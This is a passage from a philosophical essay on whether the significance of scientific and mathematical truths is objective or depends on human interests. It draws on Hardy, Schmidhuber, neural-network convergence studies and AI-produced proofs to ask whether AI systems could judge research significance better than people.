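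Even contact with aliens might not settle the matter, because we would be most likely to find the ones who resemble us. Swartz points out that people who listen for radio signals must assume that alien science is recognizably like ours. Any civilization they detected would have built transmitters, and so would probably have taken an interest in electricity and magnetism, but we could not infer that most civilizations share that interest.

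In Stanisław Lem's novel *His Master's Voice*, scientists receive what may be a message from space and never establish whether it is one. Simons, in *A Philosophy of First Contact*, concludes from Lem's novels that on first contact with aliens we might lack the right questions as well as the right answers. If so, we could not compare our ranking of questions by importance with the rankings of the inquirers who differ from us most.

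### What an inquirer already knows

Two groups can also find different things interesting without having different needs. In Grimm's imagined world, where nearly every animal glows, people may eat, sleep and fear predators just as we do, but a housefly amazes them because they have different expectations about animals.

Grimm also gives the example of Brownian motion, the constant jittering of tiny particles in a fluid. It fascinated physicists around 1900 because it seemed to conflict with what they thought the laws of nature allowed. A community that had known the right laws from the beginning would have expected the jittering and might have ignored it.

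Grimm thinks that expectations determine which particular things are interesting, but not which broad questions are. He admits that this distinction is hard to apply to the Big Bang, which is both an event and a topic. He thinks a person would be wrong to find it dull.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber turned a similar idea into a formula, which he explains in *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008). His theory is that data are interesting to an observer in proportion to how fast the observer is getting better at compressing them, which means storing them in fewer bits without losing anything. In its simplest form:

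I(D, O, t) = C(D, O, t − 1) − C(D, O, t)

C(D, O, t) is the number of bits that observer O needs at time t to store the data D, including any rules for reconstructing the data. The interest, I, is the number of bits the observer has just learned to save.

Suppose Ana studies three strings of 1,000 zeros and ones for an hour. The first alternates, which she sees at a glance. The second records coin flips. In the third, the first half is random, but each digit in the second half is the opposite of the corresponding digit in the first. Once she notices this, she needs to store only the first 500 digits and perhaps 30 bits for the rule. Ben also studies the third string, but he already knows the rule.

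| Data and observer | Bits before | Bits after | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating digits, Ana | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Coin flips, Ana | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Second half reverses the first, Ana | 1,000 | 530 | 470 |
| Second half reverses the first, Ben | 530 | 530 | 0 |

The alternating string bores Ana because she has nothing left to learn about it, and the coin flips bore her because they contain no pattern to learn. If she could remember only 100 digits at a time, she could not compare the two halves of the third string, and it would bore her too. So interest depends on what an observer knows and can compute, not on what the observer needs. A porpoise and a robot with the same data and abilities would find the same strings interesting, even though their needs differ.

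Schmidhuber designed the measure partly as a reward for artificial agents, so that they would look for patterns they could learn and ignore noise. The measure fits neither view of significance neatly, because interest varies between observers, but for any given observer it is a fact that does not depend on hunger, fear or any practical aim.

However, it has two problems as an account of significance. The first is that it implies a law stops being interesting once someone has fully learned it, though Newton's laws are still important to physicists who learned them at school. Simple accounts based on curiosity have the same problem. One could instead add up all the bits a law has ever saved, which would bring the measure close to Poincaré's idea that important facts save thought.

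The second problem is that the number of bits saved depends on the observer's data. Someone who has recorded millions of letter counts could save many bits by finding a pattern in them. If she had only a few observations of stars, then under the formula the pattern in the letters would be more interesting to her than a law of astronomy. An observer's data depend in turn on its senses, its surroundings and what it has chosen to collect. Rescher's moles and porpoises could therefore both follow Schmidhuber's formula exactly and still study different things.

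### Do neural networks converge?

Researchers can compare artificial neural networks that learned from different data, even though they can't compare human science with alien science. A network turns each picture or sentence into a long list of numbers, called a representation. Two networks represent things similarly if they place the same items close together, for example if both place a wolf near a dog and far from a teapot.

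In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that the representations in different neural networks are converging on a shared model of reality. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's idea that what we see are shadows of a deeper reality. To compare two networks, they took each item's 10 nearest neighbors in one and counted how many were also among its 10 nearest in the other. Among 78 vision networks, the more capable ones resembled one another more. Better language models also resembled vision networks more, even though they had learned from text and the vision networks from pictures.

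The resemblance between the language and vision networks was still modest. The highest score was about 0.16, on a scale where 1 means that all the neighbors match. That is far higher than the score of about 0.01 that two unrelated networks would get by chance with about a thousand items.

In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Rishi Jha and colleagues reported more striking results for text alone. They trained a system to translate one language model's representations into another's without showing it any matching pairs. The translations came close to the second model's own representations, with similarities as high as 0.92 out of 1. This would hardly be possible if the two models had arranged the same meanings in unrelated ways.

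In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić show that part of the apparent convergence came from how researchers had measured it. Larger networks can score as more similar just because they are larger. They corrected for this by comparing each score with the scores they got after shuffling the items. Most of the convergence in overall arrangement then disappeared, but networks trained on pictures and networks trained on text still matched in which items were near neighbors.

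These results support a limited convergence in categories. Even that convergence may partly reflect human interests, because the networks were trained on photographs people took and sentences people wrote. There are many more pictures of dogs online than of individual grains of sand. The networks also had similar tasks, such as predicting missing words or matching pictures with captions, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that systems built for narrow purposes might not converge.

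The results provide very little evidence about whether networks would find the same questions important. Two networks could both represent wolves as similar to dogs without either being disposed to investigate how wolves became dogs. To test this, researchers would have to let very different systems choose what to investigate, then compare their choices.

### What shared needs could explain

If every inquirer we met ranked questions as we do, objectivists would have a simple explanation, but so would those who think significance depends on interests. Any creature that survives for long has to predict what will happen around it and control some of it. Knowledge of causes and general laws helps with both, so even creatures that agreed about nothing else might all value it.

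Biologists explain many similarities between unrelated animals by the similar problems those animals face. Octopuses and mammals, for example, evolved similar eyes separately. A biologist interviewed in Nautilus' *Life Beyond Human Has to Play by the Rules* says that the problems animals face have a limited number of solutions, and expects the same to be true on other planets. But this doesn't show that eyes would be valuable to a creature with no use for sight. Similarly, if all inquirers were interested in physics, that might show only that physics is useful to all of them, or that their curiosity grew out of similar practical needs.

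Agreement therefore supports objectivism less when the inquirers have more in common. Suppose we start out 50 percent confident in objectivism, and think agreement is 80 percent likely if it is true. If the inquirers' needs were so different that agreement would be only 10 percent likely on the interest-dependent view, finding it should raise our confidence in objectivism to about 89 percent. But if they shared enough needs to make agreement 60 percent likely on that view, our confidence should rise only to about 57 percent. Minsky's aliens fit the second case, since he expects them to think like us because they face the same constraints.

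A better test would use inquirers who can observe the world but not act on it, like the intelligent trees the philosopher Michael Dummett imagined. James Woodward, whom Grimm quotes, thinks it reasonable to conjecture that if we had been such trees, we "would never have developed the notions of causation and explanation" that we have.

A barometer shows why he might be right. Its reading falls before a storm because low air pressure affects both the barometer and the weather. People can push the needle down by hand and see that no storm follows, so they have a reason to distinguish a sign of storms from a cause of them. A tree that only wanted to know when to expect rain could rely on the barometer without ever asking why it worked.

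The conjecture is not certain, because natural events sometimes interfere with things as an agent would. If a falling branch jammed the barometer's needle, a tree that trusted the reading might expect a storm that never came. After enough such mistakes, trees might find that they could not predict well without some idea of what depends on what. They would then have something like our notion of a cause, but they would have developed it to predict events rather than to control them.

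If Woodward is right, the trees would not value explanatory depth as he and Hitchcock define it, because depth concerns what would happen if someone or something intervened. Objectivists could say that the trees are missing something important, and a defender of the interest-dependent view could answer that such explanations are important to beings who act, but not to trees. The thought experiment does not show which of them is right.

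If the trees did want to know why storms occur, even when the answer would not improve their predictions, that would be better evidence for objectivism than any agreement among creatures that build things. But someone could still trace the question's importance to the trees' curiosity. We can imagine inquirers who share fewer and fewer of our interests, but a being with no interests at all would have no reason to ask one question before another.

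## Mathematics, where true theorems are unlimited

A simple computer program that lists theorems comes close to being an inquirer with no interests. In *A beginning for mathematics*, the mathematician Daniel Litt (2026) imagines a computer or a monkey that starts from the axioms of set theory, from which mathematicians can derive nearly everything they prove. It applies the rules of logic repeatedly, ignoring what the symbols mean. Given unlimited time, it would write down every theorem that follows from the axioms. It could also pose every open problem by listing all possible mathematical statements in alphabetical order. Litt concludes that proving theorems can't be the goal of mathematics.

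Almost everything on such a list would be worthless. There are 81 million ways to multiply one four-digit number by another, and each gives a theorem that nobody wants to read, such as 4,721 × 3,608 = 17,033,368.

This makes mathematics a clearer test of the two views than natural science. When scientists disagree about a result's importance, they may really disagree about the evidence for it or its uses. In mathematics we can mostly set both aside, because a proof settles whether a theorem is true and most theorems have no known use. Tao (2026) points out in *Math 2.0* that mathematicians broadly agree about which proofs are correct, even when they disagree about which mathematics is interesting.

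Unification is also harder to apply to mathematics. A new law of physics can reduce the number of facts that physicists have to accept without explanation, but a new theorem can't reduce the number of axioms, since it already follows from them. If theorems differ in importance, something else must explain the difference.

### Hardy's serious theorems

The English number theorist G. H. Hardy gave the best-known account of that difference in *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940). Hardy, who was proud that his work had no practical use, called the theorems that matter "serious". He considered a theorem serious if the ideas it connects are significant, and an idea significant if it can be connected in a natural and illuminating way with many other mathematical ideas.

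Hardy thought that significant ideas have a certain generality and depth. General ideas turn up in many constructions and help prove theorems of many kinds. He pictured ideas in layers, with the deeper ones further down. Euclid needed only the idea of divisibility to prove that there are infinitely many primes, the whole numbers above one that are divisible only by themselves and one. The prime number theorem gives an estimate of how many primes lie below any large number. Mathematicians had to use the theory of functions of complex numbers to prove it, so Hardy considered it much deeper than Euclid's theorem.

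Hardy's example of a theorem that is not serious is that 8712 and 9801 are the only four-digit numbers that are exact multiples of their reversals (8712 = 4 × 2178 and 9801 = 9 × 1089), leaving out numbers that end in zero or read the same both ways. He thought facts like this belonged in puzzle columns.

The Riemann hypothesis, by contrast, links two fields. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, explains that Bernhard Riemann discovered a close connection between the irregular pattern of the primes and an object called the zeta function. For any number s greater than 1, the function is an endless sum over the whole numbers:

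ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + ...

In the eighteenth century, Leonhard Euler showed that this sum equals a product with one factor, 1/(1 − 1/p^s), for each prime p. The two are equal because every whole number above one factors into primes in exactly one way. Riemann extended the function to complex numbers and in 1859 proposed that, apart from some easily found exceptions, all the points where it equals zero lie on a single line.

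The positions of those points limit how irregular the primes can be. A standard formula gives an estimate of 78,628 primes below one million, which is 130 more than the true number, 78,498. If Riemann was right, the error at one million has to be less than 550, and the error at larger numbers can grow only a little faster than their square roots. We can check this at one million by counting, but the hypothesis also covers numbers far too large for anyone to count up to.

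Hardy worked on the Riemann hypothesis, and he believed mathematicians discover a reality outside them. On his account, the hypothesis would be serious even if nobody cared about primes. He accepted that serious theorems tend to lead to further discoveries, but he called these consequences "merely the evidence" for a theorem's seriousness.

### Whether depth and connection depend on what people have built

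Hardy's account is a strong form of objectivism, but we judge connections by the mathematics people have developed. Perhaps prime numbers have so many connections because mathematicians have studied them for more than two thousand years, while few have worked on reversed digits.

There is more to the reversals than Hardy's example suggests. The equation 9801 = 9 × 1089 has a counterpart in every number base from three upward. In base eight, for instance, 7 times 1067 is 7601. In 2014 the mathematician Neil Sloane studied such numbers in bases up to 100, using networks of points and arrows whose structure he found interesting and poorly understood. If thousands of people had worked on reversals for two centuries, they might have developed a large body of related ideas, and reversals might look serious by Hardy's standard.

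Depth raises a similar doubt. In 1921 Hardy said that a proof of the prime number theorem without complex functions seemed extraordinarily unlikely, and that finding one would mean rewriting the theory. Atle Selberg and Paul Erdős found one in 1948. An objectivist can say that Hardy was wrong about the theorem's depth, which suggests that depth is something people can be wrong about. But mathematicians had judged its depth by the proofs they knew, and they can rarely show that no shallower proof of a theorem exists.

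Even so, people's choices don't explain everything. Some people chose to study primes and others functions of complex numbers, but nobody chose how much the second subject would reveal about the first. If mathematicians had created the connection by caring about it, it could not have surprised them.

The two examples also differ in whether they depend on notation. Thirteen is prime however we write it, but 9801 is a multiple of its reversal only because we write numbers in base ten, probably because we have ten fingers. Aliens with eight fingers would notice different reversals but the same primes. Dependence on notation can't be the whole difference, though, because the 81 million products also hold in any notation.

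The connections therefore seem independent of us, but which ones we can see depends on the subjects we have developed. Hardy can rank primes above reversals, but he can't compare either with ideas from the countless subjects nobody has developed, some of which might be better connected than primes. His definition also requires connections to be "illuminating", and what illuminates a subject for one kind of mind might not for another. An objectivist can accept a definition that refers to minds, as long as it doesn't refer to what those minds want.

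### Cheap proofs and scarce problems

Until 2026, mathematicians rarely had to separate a problem's importance from its difficulty, because solving an important problem usually took great skill. On September 8, OpenAI announced that an AI system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe fluid flow. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the company released 377 results in October, most of them from a single prompt.

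Then on November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that he published 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, instead of an ordinary paper. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked it. Torres notes that these checks establish the theorem without explaining the proof.

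Now that solutions are so much easier to produce, promising problems are scarcer. In a post on September 8, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) compared the situation to a country surrounded by ocean but short of drinking water. Anyone can make up new problems, such as finding the 10^10^10th digit of pi, but hardly any are worth attention.

### Whether people create the value they assign

In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, the computer scientist Mark Braverman (2026) argues that people determine which few theorems are good. For decades, he says, mathematicians could avoid asking what makes a theorem good by treating a result as important if it helped reach an established goal or overcame a notorious obstacle. Someone still had to set the goals, much as someone has to care about the root questions in Kitcher's significance graphs. Now that machines can overcome obstacles on demand,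 Braverman thinks that mathematicians have to decide openly what counts as good research, and that changing the standards is part of their job.

He argues that all true theorems are logically equivalent, since each is simply true, and that most have no direct practical application. He concludes that their significance "comes from the value we assign to them".

The two premises rule out truth and practical use as the source of the difference, but not generality, depth or connection, which were Hardy's candidates. Two theorems that follow from the same axioms can still differ greatly in content, and a person can know one for years without suspecting the other. So Braverman needs a further premise, that no feature of a theorem makes it worth valuing. The fact that people assign value doesn't establish this premise, because they may be responding to real differences, as emergency room nurses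 do when they give priority to sicker patients.

Mathematicians also give reasons when they assign value, such as that a theorem is general or that it connects two subjects. If assigning value were enough to create it, these reasons would be unnecessary, and mathematicians could make a product of two four-digit numbers as important as the Riemann hypothesis by agreeing that it is. Braverman says that such choices are difficult and that mathematicians must take responsibility for them, not that they are arbitrary. But if the choices are difficult because people can get them wrong, we need to know what those people would be wrong about.

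Braverman could say that people can be wrong about what serves their own interests. In 1844 the German schoolteacher Hermann Grassmann published an early theory of what mathematicians now call vector spaces. Hardly anyone read it, though the subject later became basic to geometry and physics. If significance came only from the value people assigned at the time, mathematicians made no mistake by ignoring his theory. More plausibly, they already cared about geometric problems it could have helped them solve. Braverman can then count their neglect as a mistake, but the value they actually assigned no longer determines what was significant.

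Braverman also compares proofs to gold, arguing that if someone invented alchemy and the price of gold collapsed within hours, nobody would accuse appraisers of unfairly changing their standards. The comparison works well for the credit people earn by producing proofs, which should fall when proofs become easy to produce, but less well for the importance of theorems. Gold would still conduct electricity and resist rust if it were cheap, and the Riemann hypothesis would have the same implications for the primes if it became easy to prove.

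Braverman says that AI can help people explore and evaluate mathematics but "cannot decide what matters to *us*". This is true if deciding means making something matter, as only I can decide to care about a hobby. But a theorem might matter for reasons we haven't noticed, and an AI system might notice them first.

### What mathematics is for

Braverman wants mathematicians to decide together how much weight to give understanding, competition, joy, education and applications. But Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, doubts that they have ever agreed on why they value the things they do. Some want to discover new truths and others want people to understand them. Mathematicians also disagree about whether their value to society lies in their theorems or in the students they train to think clearly. Baker thinks they could ignore these differences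 because the goals used to go together. Only well-trained people could prove important theorems, so a proof was also a sign of understanding.

Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, list four functions of mathematics: discovering fundamental truths about the universe, forming part of human culture, providing tools for applications and developing people's minds. A result can serve one of these functions much better than others. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis established a fundamental truth in November, but because it was 17 million lines long, it could not immediately add much to human culture or to anyone's intellectual development.

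Three of the four functions concern what mathematics does for people. The first doesn't mention people, and an objectivist would say it is what makes a theorem important. But calling a truth "fundamental" assumes that some truths matter more than others, so the list can't explain why they do.

Etingof and Gerovitch expect society to need mathematicians to formulate and prioritize questions, but they allow that AI may eventually become better at this too. Calling one judge of questions better than another implies a standard that both could fail to meet. Braverman, by contrast, holds that mathematicians have a right to assign value, which they would keep even if someone else were more skilled at it. Both views could be correct, because having the right to choose doesn't guarantee choosing well. A town, for example, has the right to choose what to build even if an outside architect has better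 judgment.

In *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress* (2026), the philosopher and mathematician Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts two models of mathematical progress. On the checklist model, mathematics advances when someone proves another item on a list of major problems that people drew up fairly recently. On what she calls the generative encounter model, progress is open-ended, and its direction is for now "subject to negotiation" with ideas of human purpose, desire and experience.

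The checklist model makes progress easy to measure. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of seven problems, and we can count how many have been solved. But counting solutions doesn't explain why those seven belong on the list, or what mathematicians should do once all seven are solved. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, ask whether mathematics is about to be "solved", as many people say chess and Go have been. The comparison fits the checklist model best, because both games have rules that determine who wins. Logic has rules for which proofs are valid, but they don't give mathematics a final goal.

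Kasirzadeh's second model combines the idea that mathematics is endless with the idea that human purposes determine which direction counts as forward, but we can accept either without the other. There could always be more mathematics to discover even if some parts of it were more important than others for everyone. So the endlessness of mathematics supports the interest-dependent view only if we also assume that human purposes determine which direction counts as forward. Her phrase "for the time being" also leaves room for that to change.

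In *The End of Mathematics* (2026), Litt describes how progress might stall even if AI became far better than people at mathematics. He offers this as a future to avoid, not a prediction. In this scenario, universities keep rewarding people for papers and theorems, which are now "mispriced", so people ask AI systems to pick conjectures, settle them and check the results. Nobody reads most of the output, not even its authors. Litt already sees such wasted effort. Three groups found very similar proofs of a conjecture in probability theory at almost the same time, and AI companies were replicating one another's results.

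On the checklist model, mathematics in this story is still progressing, because the list keeps getting shorter. People who think mathematics serves human understanding would call this situation a failure. An objectivist could agree and add that the loss is serious *because* some of the unread theorems are important. The story therefore counts against measuring progress by the number of solved problems, but it doesn't favor either view of what makes a theorem significant.

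### Tao on problems and the work they lead to

Tao gives two reasons why most problems deserve no attention. Either they show no sign of leading to new insights or connections, or they are so easy or so hard, given known techniques, that nobody would learn anything from trying them. The first reason is close to Hardy's idea of a serious theorem. The second depends on who is working on the problem, since one that challenges today's mathematicians might have been hopeless in 1800 and might be routine for an AI system. A problem can therefore be worth posing for one group and not for another, even if the theorem that solves it is equally important for both.

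Fermat's last theorem illustrates the difference. It says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. In 1816 the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss wrote that it interested him very little as an isolated statement, because he could easily write down many others that nobody could prove or refute. By Hardy's standard this was a reasonable opinion at the time. But mathematicians learned much more from working on the proof than from the statement itself. Attempts to prove the theorem helped create much of modern algebraic number theory, and Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s by connecting two subjects that had seemed far apart.

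Tao thinks that AI can now deliver the solution without these benefits. Tao (2026) wrote that "the problem is solved; but at the cost of lessons learned", and also listed insights, collaborations and new targets as losses. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), a declaration that Tao published, 25 Fields medalists argue that AI companies harm mathematics by using unsolved problems as benchmarks. Tao (2026) had earlier proposed that the companies compete to announce new insights instead of solutions.

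But if a problem's worth lay in the human effort it drew, strange results would follow. Clumsy notation, or anything else that made a problem needlessly harder, would make it more valuable. A mathematician who quickly found a short proof would destroy most of the problem's worth, just as an AI system would. And if thousands of people calculated digits of pi by hand, that task would become as worthwhile as the study of primes.

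The difficulty of a proof is also a poor measure of a theorem's worth. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the former mathematician David Bessis (2026) describes what he considers the second-best theorem he ever found. The creative work behind it drained him, but he calls the theorem "shockingly easy to prove" once the preliminary ideas are in place, and those are even easier. If he is right about its quality, a good theorem can have an easy proof.

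Tao values the work on a problem for what it reveals, not for the effort itself, which explains why effort spent on digits of pi would mostly be wasted. But this means that some problems are better than others before anyone has worked on them, because of the ideas the work would lead to. Whether a problem leads to such ideas depends partly on mathematics and partly on what the people working on it already know. Tao's criterion also has the same difficulty as Feynman's definition of an important problem, since we still need to know which insights and connections are worth having.

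Some of the insights Tao describes as lost may be recoverable. Torres reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years, so people may eventually extract new ideas from it. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, suggests giving "motivated explanations" the kind of academic credit that historically went to new proofs of open problems. But later readers can't recover the collaborations that would have formed, or the skills people would have gained by trying to find the proof themselves. These matter because of what they do for people, and an objectivist has no reason to count them toward the theorem's significance.

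Understanding can also affect which problems mathematicians choose next. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, the mathematician Henry Cohn (2026) argues that people can't simply tell mathematicians which answers they need, because without enough understanding they can't work out what they need to know. If so, a community that collected solutions without understanding them would gradually get worse at recognizing important problems, whether their importance came from the theorems or from the community's interests.

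## Whether an AI could judge significance better than people do

If mathematicians became worse at recognizing important problems, they might want an AI system to do it for them. Some people think that no system could do it better than people, however capable it was, because importance depends on what people care about. Braverman seems to have this in mind when he denies that a machine can decide what matters to "us". Khosrowi (2026), in *Automating Pursuitworthiness*, describes a similar view without endorsing it. On that view, discoveries are significant because humans played the right role in deciding that they are, so it is trivially up to humans what is significant. The argument has two premises:

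1. Human interests fix what is significant.
2. If people's interests fix a property, nobody can judge that property better than they can.
3. So no AI system can judge significance better than people do.

Objectivists reject the first premise. But even someone who accepts it should reject the argument, because the second premise is false.

Railton imagines a traveler named Lonnie who feels miserable in a foreign country and craves milk. Lonnie wants to settle his stomach, but he doesn't realize he is dehydrated. Milk is hard to digest and would make him worse, while clear fluids would soon help. What is good for Lonnie depends on his own aims and body, but a doctor can still judge it better than he can, because people often can't tell that they are dehydrated.

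Colors may depend on people in a similar way. *Response-Dependence Theories* (Pettit, 2005) discusses the idea that a thing is red if and only if it would look red under normal conditions. Philosophers who accept this still agree that people's impressions of color can be wrong. Someone who buys a coat under orange streetlights may misjudge its color, and a machine that measures reflected light may get it right, even if being red depends on how things look to people.

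A defender could limit the second premise to what people want for its own sake. The doctor corrects Lonnie about milk, not about wanting to feel better. But people can be wrong even about that. Someone may sincerely say that Russian history fascinates her, though she has abandoned every book she started on it and finished a dozen about bridges. Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, suggest that language models trained on a person's own writing could help her recognize her values as they shift. A machine might then be more accurate than she is about what she cares about. The argument is still right that the machine couldn't make her care about something just by judging that she does.

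### Forecasting, tracing and setting

An AI system might surpass people in any of three ways:

- **Forecasting** is predicting what people will come to value.
- **Tracing** is working out which research would serve the questions people care about.
- **Setting** is determining which questions matter.

If significance depends on human interests, an AI system could still be better than people at forecasting which findings will matter to them and tracing how findings bear on their interests, and the only task it could not take over is setting those interests.

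Imagine a charity that funds research on a common kind of dizziness. Tiny crystals of calcium carbonate in the inner ear help people sense movement, and when some of them come loose the room can seem to spin. The charity receives 40 proposals, including a study of how pond snails mend cracks in their shells. Its specialists rank the study last. An AI system ranks it first, because snail shells are also mostly calcium carbonate and a protein the snails use to bind new crystals resembles one in the human ear. (The crystals are real, but the protein is invented.) Ear specialists and snail specialists don't read each other's research. The charity's specialists give the study a 1 in 100 chance of leading to a treatment, while the system gives it 1 in 5.

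Suppose the system's reasoning is sound and the study does lead to a treatment. The charity already wanted to cure dizziness, so the system did not change what anyone cared about. In a significance graph, it would have corrected an arrow and left the weight of the root alone. It judged the study better than the specialists did by the standard of the patients' own interests, and it didn't need to care about dizziness to do so. If it had ranked the study first because it considered shells more important than sick people, then on the interest-dependent view the charity could have ignored the ranking without missing anything.

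Researchers have built systems that look for neglected connections. In *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, Sourati and Evans (2023) modeled what scientists had published, who had worked on what, and with whom. A researcher who knows a material is more likely to connect it with some property if a collaborator has studied that property. Sourati and Evans used such models to predict discoveries and to find promising hypotheses that people were unlikely to think of. In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) reduced 16,068 papers about language models to combinations of 273 recurring ideas. They then looked for new combinations that fit together well but that no existing group of authors was likely to propose.

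However, an idea can make sense and be neglected without being worth pursuing. Probably nobody has compared the number of e's in each library book with the rainfall on the day it was printed, and nobody needs to. As Khosrowi points out, the fact that people wouldn't make a discovery without help doesn't show that they should make it. The snail study matters because of its connection to dizziness, not because the specialists overlooked it.

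A forecast of what people will value is good evidence of significance only if they will value it because they have learned more, and not because of fashion or funding. In 1866, someone who predicted that biologists would one day honor Mendel's paper would have judged it better than Nägeli did. But someone in 1810 could also have correctly predicted that phrenology, the attempt to read character from the shape of the skull, would fascinate people for decades, and this would not have made phrenology a good guide to character. Khosrowi warns against treating research as worthwhile because it is likely to happen. Researchers may be likely to connect two ideas mainly because well-connected institutions work on them.

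If significance depends on human interests, an AI system cannot set it, however accurate its judgments are. On this view, when people begin to care about how stars form, they make the question significant rather than detect an importance it already had. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, compare the choice of research questions to an election. Even if an AI system could predict the winner with certainty, its prediction would not replace the election, because the result gets its authority from citizens who deliberate and vote. Heidari and Mohseni conclude that people should choose which questions science pursues even if AI understands human values perfectly.

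This comparison supports a claim about who has the right to choose, but it doesn't show that significance depends on an actual choice. An election has no winner until people vote, but a cure for malaria matters to a child with malaria before any committee meets. Heidari and Mohseni cite Kitcher, but his standard is what well-informed citizens would choose, whether or not they ever deliberate. An AI system could in principle work out what they would choose. Heidari and Mohseni have a better case when there is no single answer, as with Clara, whose vote depended on the order in which she heard two talks. People may then have to settle the matter by actually discussing it.

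In practice, tracing is hard to separate from setting, which makes it difficult for people to choose the goals and leave AI to find the best way to reach them. Khosrowi notes that people often discover their goals and values as research proceeds. Research on machine learning, for example, raised questions about bias and fairness that then influenced what researchers studied next. The charity might likewise find, three years into the snail study, that it also wants to know how animals build shells at all.

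### The objectivist's argument

An objectivist can argue for the opposite conclusion:

1. Significance is a feature that truths have whatever anyone wants, such as explanatory depth.
2. Detecting such a feature is a skill, and the best human performance is not the upper limit of that skill.
3. So an AI system might come to judge significance better than people do.

Chess makes the second premise plausible. Whether a move wins doesn't depend on what players think of it, and computers have long played better than any person. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) also found that the best model used computing power more efficiently than human experts when designing experiments on a given problem. But Sherburn supplied the problems, so the study didn't test how well models choose which questions to investigate.

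A chess program can surpass human players because the rules determine who has won. In 2017 AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without studying any human games. Nobody has a comparable rule for deciding which of two research questions is deeper. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) say in *TASTE* that to evaluate AI on the tasks that are hardest to verify, we have to treat human judgment as the correct answer, although people often disagree.

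Training on human approval has the same problem. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict which of two papers from the same field and period had more citations, then used its judgments to reward another model for proposing research ideas. They define a paper's potential impact as the number of citations it should be expected to receive over all future years, but they had to train on the citations papers had already received. By that measure, Mendel's paper would have seemed minor for more than thirty years, and a model that predicted citations perfectly over that period would have underrated it, as his contemporaries did.

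Such training does not limit a system to the level of the average scientist, though. Suppose that 101 scientists judge which of two questions is deeper, and that each independently has a 60 percent chance of being right. The majority will be right about 98 percent of the time, so a system that learned to predict the majority would do better than any one of them. But on questions where each scientist has only a 40 percent chance of being right, the majority will be right only about 2 percent of the time, so the system's predictions will usually be wrong too.

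Combining many people's judgments removes errors that vary from person to person, but not errors that most people share. Evans (2026) reports in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* that thousands of scientists who rated research ideas favored ideas like their own and cared more about whether an idea was probably true than whether it was new. The preference for ideas like their own might partly cancel out across many scientists, but a shared preference for safe ideas would not. To avoid shared errors, developers would need to reward a system for something other than people's approval, such as how much its chosen questions explained. They would then need a way to measure explanation, and the existing measures conflict.

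### Verdicts that people cannot check

If a system became better than people at detecting depth, people might be unable to tell. If it ranked a question first for reasons no human could follow, its verdict would look the same to us as a mistake.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was also far too long for anyone to read, but independent programs could check each step, whereas no program can certify that a question is important. Heidari and Mohseni distinguish verified findings, which have passed checks the scientific community accepts, from understood findings, which people can also explain, defend and challenge. Doctors used general anesthesia for more than a century without fully understanding it, because they could see that it worked. A judgment about depth that nobody can follow is not understood either, and it is much harder to verify than an anesthetic. Even if people spent twenty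 years on the recommended question and learned a great deal, they wouldn't know what they would have learned from the question they passed over.

People could instead rely on the system's record. If its rankings had been right in 90 of the 100 cases they could check, they might trust it in cases they couldn't check. But people can check only the cases they understand. One system might have learned to detect depth, and another to detect what seems deep to people. The two could agree in every checked case and disagree in the rest, just as "green" and "grue" both apply to every emerald examined so far but imply different colors for the others.

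Heidari and Mohseni recommend that people adopt an AI system's proposals only for reasons they can state, and that they keep real authority to reject them. This would guard against bad advice, but if people had to understand why each question mattered, they would have to reject the advice that went furthest beyond human judgment. They could accept more of that advice if the system's record of good advice on similar questions counted as a reason.

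None of this shows that an AI system couldn't judge significance better than we do, since a skill can exist without anyone being able to confirm it. The gap is also smaller where people want a practical result, because the charity can find out whether patients stop feeling dizzy without understanding the snail protein. But if people want to understand why something happens, an answer that no human can follow won't give them what they want, however deep it is. On the interest-dependent view, such an answer may have little epistemic significance for us, while for an objectivist it could be the most significant truth there is.

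### Whether depth gives us a reason

People might also wonder why they should care about the deepest truths. Suppose an AI system reports that the deepest undiscovered truth concerns a family of mathematical structures, and that every living mathematician would need decades of study to grasp it. Mathematicians who believed the report could still reasonably ask whether that study would be a good use of their lives.

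Railton describes a character called Knave who can tell which people and institutions are just and takes this into account in his schemes. Knave has no particular wish to be just, though he doesn't think justice is a myth. Railton uses him to show that applying a standard correctly is different from valuing what it measures. Similarly, someone could rank truths by depth without error and have no wish to learn the deepest ones.

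The objectivist can answer that a significant truth is by definition one we have reason to seek. But the first premise then means that depth gives people a reason to pursue a truth regardless of what they want. That is a stronger claim than that some truths are deeper than others, and Kitcher and Dasgupta doubted it. If "significance" just means depth, the argument shows at most that an AI system might measure depth better than people do, and we would still have to decide what to do with the measurement.

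### An AI with interests of its own

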